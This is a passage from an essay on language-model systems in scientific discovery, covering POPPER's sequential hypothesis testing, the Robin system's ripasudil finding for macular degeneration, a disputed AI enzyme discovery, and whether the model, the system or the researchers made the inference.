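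Qiu and colleagues' results contain a mild case of this. In the artificial language, the loop that kept the best of five sets of rules in each round solved 85% of the problems, while the loop with a single set solved 95%. They suggest that the extra selection may have favoured rules that fitted the 14 example phrases too closely and worked less well on new ones. They could detect this only because they had kept other phrases out of the loop. Once the results on those phrases go back to the proposer, the phrases are no longer an independent test, so further testing needs new ones.

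## Feedback from experiments, and whose inference it is

A few more translated phrases are easy to get, but new evidence about a cell or a patient can take months. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, with mathematics and program search, where a computer can often check a candidate as soon as it appears. Laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but Fang and colleagues describe the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as still often anecdotal.

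Laboratory testing limits the speed of feedback even in a field that is going well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude designed small proteins to bind 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Two outside firms had to make and test the proteins, which takes weeks however fast the model works, and at least 65% of the designs didn't bind. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI-enabled discoveries have come from areas where verification is relatively fast. A proof checker can confirm a good lemma in seconds, for example, while testing a good hypothesis about ageing could take years. The record of discoveries may therefore reflect how quickly results can be checked as much as the models' abilities.

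Some results are also hard to interpret. Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system of language-model agents, proposed a compound called KIRA6 as a possible treatment for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) reports that in laboratory tests KIRA6 was most active against one line of leukaemia cells and less active against two others. KIRA6 may work best against one form of the disease, or that cell line may be unusual in a way that has nothing to do with patients.

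A failed prediction raises a further problem. When a proof checker rejects a proof, it has found a faulty step, but a hypothesis H rarely predicts anything by itself. It needs auxiliary assumptions, A, about the instruments, the materials and whatever else could affect the result. If H and A together imply a prediction P, and P turns out to be false, it follows only that at least one of them is false:

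(H ∧ A) → P, ¬P, therefore ¬H ∨ ¬A.

When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune. They tried the same thing with Mercury, looking for a planet they called Vulcan, but this time Newton's theory was wrong.

Suppose a drug has a 30% chance of working, a cell test has an 80% chance of being sound, and an effect appears only if the drug works and the test is sound. If no effect appears, the chance that the drug works falls to (0.3 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.3 × 0.8), or about 8%. If the test had only a 50% chance of being sound, the figure would be about 18%. Laboratories can reduce the ambiguity by also testing a drug they know works. If that drug has its usual effect, the test is probably sound and the new drug probably doesn't work. A model that drops its hypothesis after every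 failure ignores the possibility that the test was unsound, but it would never learn anything about the hypothesis if it always blamed the test.

### POPPER: testing in sequence

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that tests hypotheses. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. A person supplies the hypothesis, for example that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. One language-model agent designs a test, another model judges whether the test is relevant, and a second agent writes and runs the code. The result is a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect.

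Running several tests and stopping at the first good result would be misleading. With a threshold of 10% and five independent tests, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. POPPER therefore converts each p-value into an e-value,

e = κ p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1,

and multiplies the e-values together. If there is nothing to find, an e-value averages at most 1, so the product behaves like the winnings from a series of fair bets. Someone who starts with $1 and places only fair bets has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. POPPER accepts a hypothesis when the product reaches 10, which keeps the chance of accepting a false one at or below 10%, however many tests it runs.

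For ZAP70, the figures match κ = ½, which makes e equal to 1/(2√p):

| Test that the agent designed | p-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70's activity rise and fall with that of the pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that affect ZAP70's activity also affect the pathway? | none | – |
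| Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The third test produced no p-value, and the final product implies that POPPER counted it as 0.5, the same as the worst possible result. After the fourth test, POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

Despite its name, the system tries to refute the null hypothesis, here that ZAP70 does *not* regulate interleukin-2. Repeated failures to refute it leave the original hypothesis unvalidated but don't count as refuting that hypothesis. The 10% guarantee also depends on each test having nothing to find if the null hypothesis is true, which no formula can check. The second ZAP70 test may well violate this assumption, because tissue with many immune cells would probably show more activity in both ZAP70 and the pathway's genes, even if neither regulated the other. That test multiplied the product by 5.3, and without it the product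 after four tests would be about 5.8, below the threshold. So a successful prediction can also depend on a doubtful auxiliary assumption.

Huang and colleagues measured the error rate by shuffling the data so that every hypothesis was false. On hypotheses about interleukin-2, POPPER accepted 8.2% of the false ones. With the data unshuffled, it accepted 58% of the hypotheses that an earlier genetic screen supported. It accepted 34% of the false hypotheses when the researchers removed the relevance check, and 78% when they replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. The statistics are the same in every version, so the guarantee depends on how well the model judges what follows from a hypothesis. Among the failures that the researchers analysed, 36% came from misinterpreted p-values, 28% from ineffective tests, and under 1% from invented facts.

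Nine computational biologists given the same task as POPPER had similar error rates and accepted true hypotheses about as often, though the sample was small. POPPER was nearly ten times as fast.

All of these tests used existing databases rather than new experiments. The tests of the genetic hypotheses drew on about 85 million records. Huang and colleagues showed the agent that designed the tests only the names of tables and columns, so it couldn't choose a test because the numbers looked promising. But the genetic databases are well known, and the model may have read about their contents during training. Shuffled data wouldn't reveal whether it had, because no published finding matches the shuffled data.

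### Robin: revising after laboratory results

POPPER tests a hypothesis but doesn't revise it. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, does both with the help of a laboratory. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina clears away debris by engulfing it. Robin's first hypothesis was that a drug that made these cells engulf more debris would help patients.

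| Stage | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten disease mechanisms and ranked them | Chose the disease |
| First drugs | Proposed 30 and ranked them | Took the top five to the laboratory |
| Experiments | Suggested the cell test and a follow-up | Changed one material and did all the laboratory work |
| Analysis | Wrote and ran the code | Wrote the instructions and repeated the analysis |
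| Second drugs | Proposed new candidates in light of the results | Tested ten of them |

In the first round, Y-27632, a compound that blocks a family of enzymes called ROCK, increased engulfing. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the compound affects, and the team found that the activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps cells get rid of fats, had tripled. Thakur rightly treats this as a clue to how the compound works, not as proof. The second round included ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which Japan has approved for glaucoma, and it did better than Y-27632.

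It is unclear how much better ripasudil worked. Robin's analysis agent calculated that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold, while a human analyst got 1.75-fold from the same data. The human also subtracted a background signal, but Ghareeb and colleagues say this signal was minimal, so subtracting it doesn't explain most of the gap. The team also used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, so the comparison between the two drugs needs repeating at matched doses. Ripasudil had an effect in both analyses.

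Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells, which they normally clear away, but the team used fluorescent beads because they were available. A claim about patients therefore assumes that cells that swallow more beads also clear more debris, and that clearing more debris slows the disease. If a clinical trial of ripasudil failed, either assumption could be wrong.

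Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, say that people carried out the physical experiments but "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". That overstates the AI's role, because experts also shaped the ranking of Robin's hypotheses. They compared pairs of hypotheses, and another model turned their choices into instructions for the model that judged the hypotheses. An update from May 2026, when *Nature* published the work, reports further validation in human retinal stem cells. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the paper, adds that any treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. So the experiments have confirmed an effect on cells in a dish, but nobody yet knows whether ripasudil helps people with the disease.

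It is also uncertain how much the feedback contributed. Robin's literature search had already found a paper showing that Y-27632 has this effect on retinal cells, so a second request for drugs might have produced ripasudil even without the first round's results. To find out, someone could ask Robin for a second list several times with those results and several times without them, then test both sets of drugs. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the team said the find was not a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously unexpected move by a Go-playing program.

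### The enzyme finding

A more recent case stops at an earlier stage. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on September 23 that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that researchers prompted about 950 agents to search a huge DNA database. The agents found genes for an enzyme along with repeated sequences in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing.

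In early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system did. In Peirce's terms, the agents had found a surprising fact but still lacked the hypothesis that would make it a matter of course. At most, they had a modest hypothesis that the enzyme and the repeats work together, which biologists could test by removing one and observing the other. Noticing such a pattern is still valuable. Biologists noticed the repeats in CRISPR long before they understood the repeats' function.

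The finding's independence is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the finding "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. Anthropic says that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them, according to a New York Times report carried by the Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

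The two groups' agreement is evidence that the pattern is real, but it is weaker evidence if one group's work influenced the other's, because the second group may have repeated the first's errors. Either way, the function of the enzyme system still has to be tested in the laboratory. Anthropic has its own biology laboratory, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company as saying that human scientists perform all the work there.

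### More hypotheses than tests

If models make hypotheses easy to generate while experiments stay expensive, untested hypotheses should pile up. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 American and British scientists. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

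*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. The scientists reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, but nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

These are scientists' own impressions, and a backlog can grow for other reasons, such as a cut in laboratory staff. Codreanu also told Gamble that the survey didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, so we can't tell from it whether the backlog is mostly good ideas or bad ones, which would be different problems.

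In either case, choosing what to test becomes more important. Suppose a laboratory has 100 hypotheses, of which five are true, and can test ten a year. If it picks ten at random, it will test 0.5 true ones on average. If a ranking puts two true ones in the top ten, the laboratory can test four times as many true hypotheses with the same number of experiments. The ranking relies on existing evidence, so a model that did it well would be useful even if it never tested anything. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help, though he thinks it is hard to decide what the ranking should favour, since scientists may learn little from an easy test and a lot from an expensive one. About half of the scientists also said that AI had pushed their work towards safer projects.

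### Whether needing a laboratory counts against the model

Floridi and colleagues' reply to all such systems is that models don't validate their explanations unless other systems augment them, "which only proves the point". They would say the same of a future model with an "abduction engine" attached. They compare such a model to today's models, which call on a calculator because they are unreliable at complex mathematics.

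The calculator comparison works for the abduction engine. If a model sends a multiplication to a calculator, the calculator does the multiplying. Similarly, a model that sent the evidence to another program and copied back the best explanation would not have done the abduction. But a laboratory supplies evidence, such as how brightly some cells glow, and something else still has to propose ripasudil. In Robin, a language model did that. In Floridi and colleagues' division of inquiry, abduction proposes hypotheses and induction assesses them, so the laboratory helps with the assessing.

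People also depend on outside help. Leverrier needed astronomers in Berlin to find Neptune, but he is still credited with inferring its existence. He had chosen his hypothesis over its rivals before they looked for the planet, as a doctor does when ranking diagnoses from a patient's file. Floridi and colleagues accept that human abduction also goes wrong, and they list people's safeguards: new evidence, experiments, logical scrutiny, debates "and even LLMs themselves". If a scientist can rely on a language model for criticism and still count as a reasoner, relying on scientists for evidence isn't enough to disqualify a language model.

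They could answer that people go and get evidence on their own. A driver who doubts the battery gets out and looks, whereas a model cannot check anything until somebody connects it to a tool. This difference matters when deciding what to leave a model to do unsupervised, but it concerns who can carry out an inquiry, not who can make an inference. A detective who works only from photographs and reports also depends on others to bring her the evidence, and she still infers who committed the crime.

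### Whose inference it is

Robin's conclusion that ripasudil makes retinal cells engulf more material could be attributed to the model, the whole system, or the people who designed the system.

The case for crediting the model with the inference is that it suggested ripasudil. FutureHouse's researchers gave Robin the name of a disease and had no list of candidates that included the drug. POPPER offers some experimental evidence that models contribute this sort of judgement. When its researchers replaced the model with a weaker one and kept the rest of the system the same, the share of false hypotheses that the system accepted rose from 8% to 78%. An increase that large suggests that the reasoning depended on the model as well as on the designers' rules.

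However, Robin uses several models. OpenAI's o4-mini proposed the drugs, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked them, and a separate agent analysed the data. None of them went from the question to the tested conclusion alone, which favours crediting the system with the inference. POPPER is an even clearer case, because no model in it decides that ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2. The system accepts the hypothesis when a product passes 10, and would do so even if the agent that designed the tests wrote that it found the hypothesis doubtful.

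Robin's designers also have a claim to the inference. Ghareeb and colleagues noticed that Robin almost always used its tools in the same order, so they replaced the agent that chose the order with a fixed script, which made the order of the inquiry theirs. The ranking is partly theirs as well, since the judging model's top ten shared 7.25 hypotheses on average with the experts' top ten. This brings Robin closer to the table of symptoms and causes, but the compiler of such a table has worked out every answer in advance, and nobody at FutureHouse had identified ripasudil in advance. Designing the method doesn't make every result theirs, just as a teacher who shows a student how to look for proofs can't claim every proof the student finds.

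The answer is different under Dellsén's definition of inference. If inferring means accepting a conclusion because one takes the premises to support it, the clearest candidates are the researchers who read the results, were convinced and put their names to the paper. They are also responsible for the claim if it turns out to be wrong. But people can be responsible for a conclusion without having thought of it, as a journal editor is responsible for publishing a theorem that someone else proved.

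These answers conflict less if we separate proposing a hypothesis, accepting it after a test, and setting the standard of evidence. Proposing ripasudil was o4-mini's work, a weak form of abduction that needed no laboratory. Someone who asks o4-mini about blindness in a chat window gets only a proposal. Accepting ripasudil after the test was the work of the whole system, including the people at the bench, so it is wrong to say that o4-mini tested a drug. People set the standard of evidence, just as they set POPPER's 10% threshold.

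Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it what to investigate when they were exploring a new direction. When developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. In the second case, the hypothesis comes from the scientist, and the model contributes to selection at most.

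Anthropic and Mestre disagree about how far people steered the search for the enzyme. Fang and colleagues propose that scientists choose which experiments to run while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis that led to it. If such a record included the prompts, it could show whether a person or a model first suggested looking for enzymes that occur with repeated DNA.
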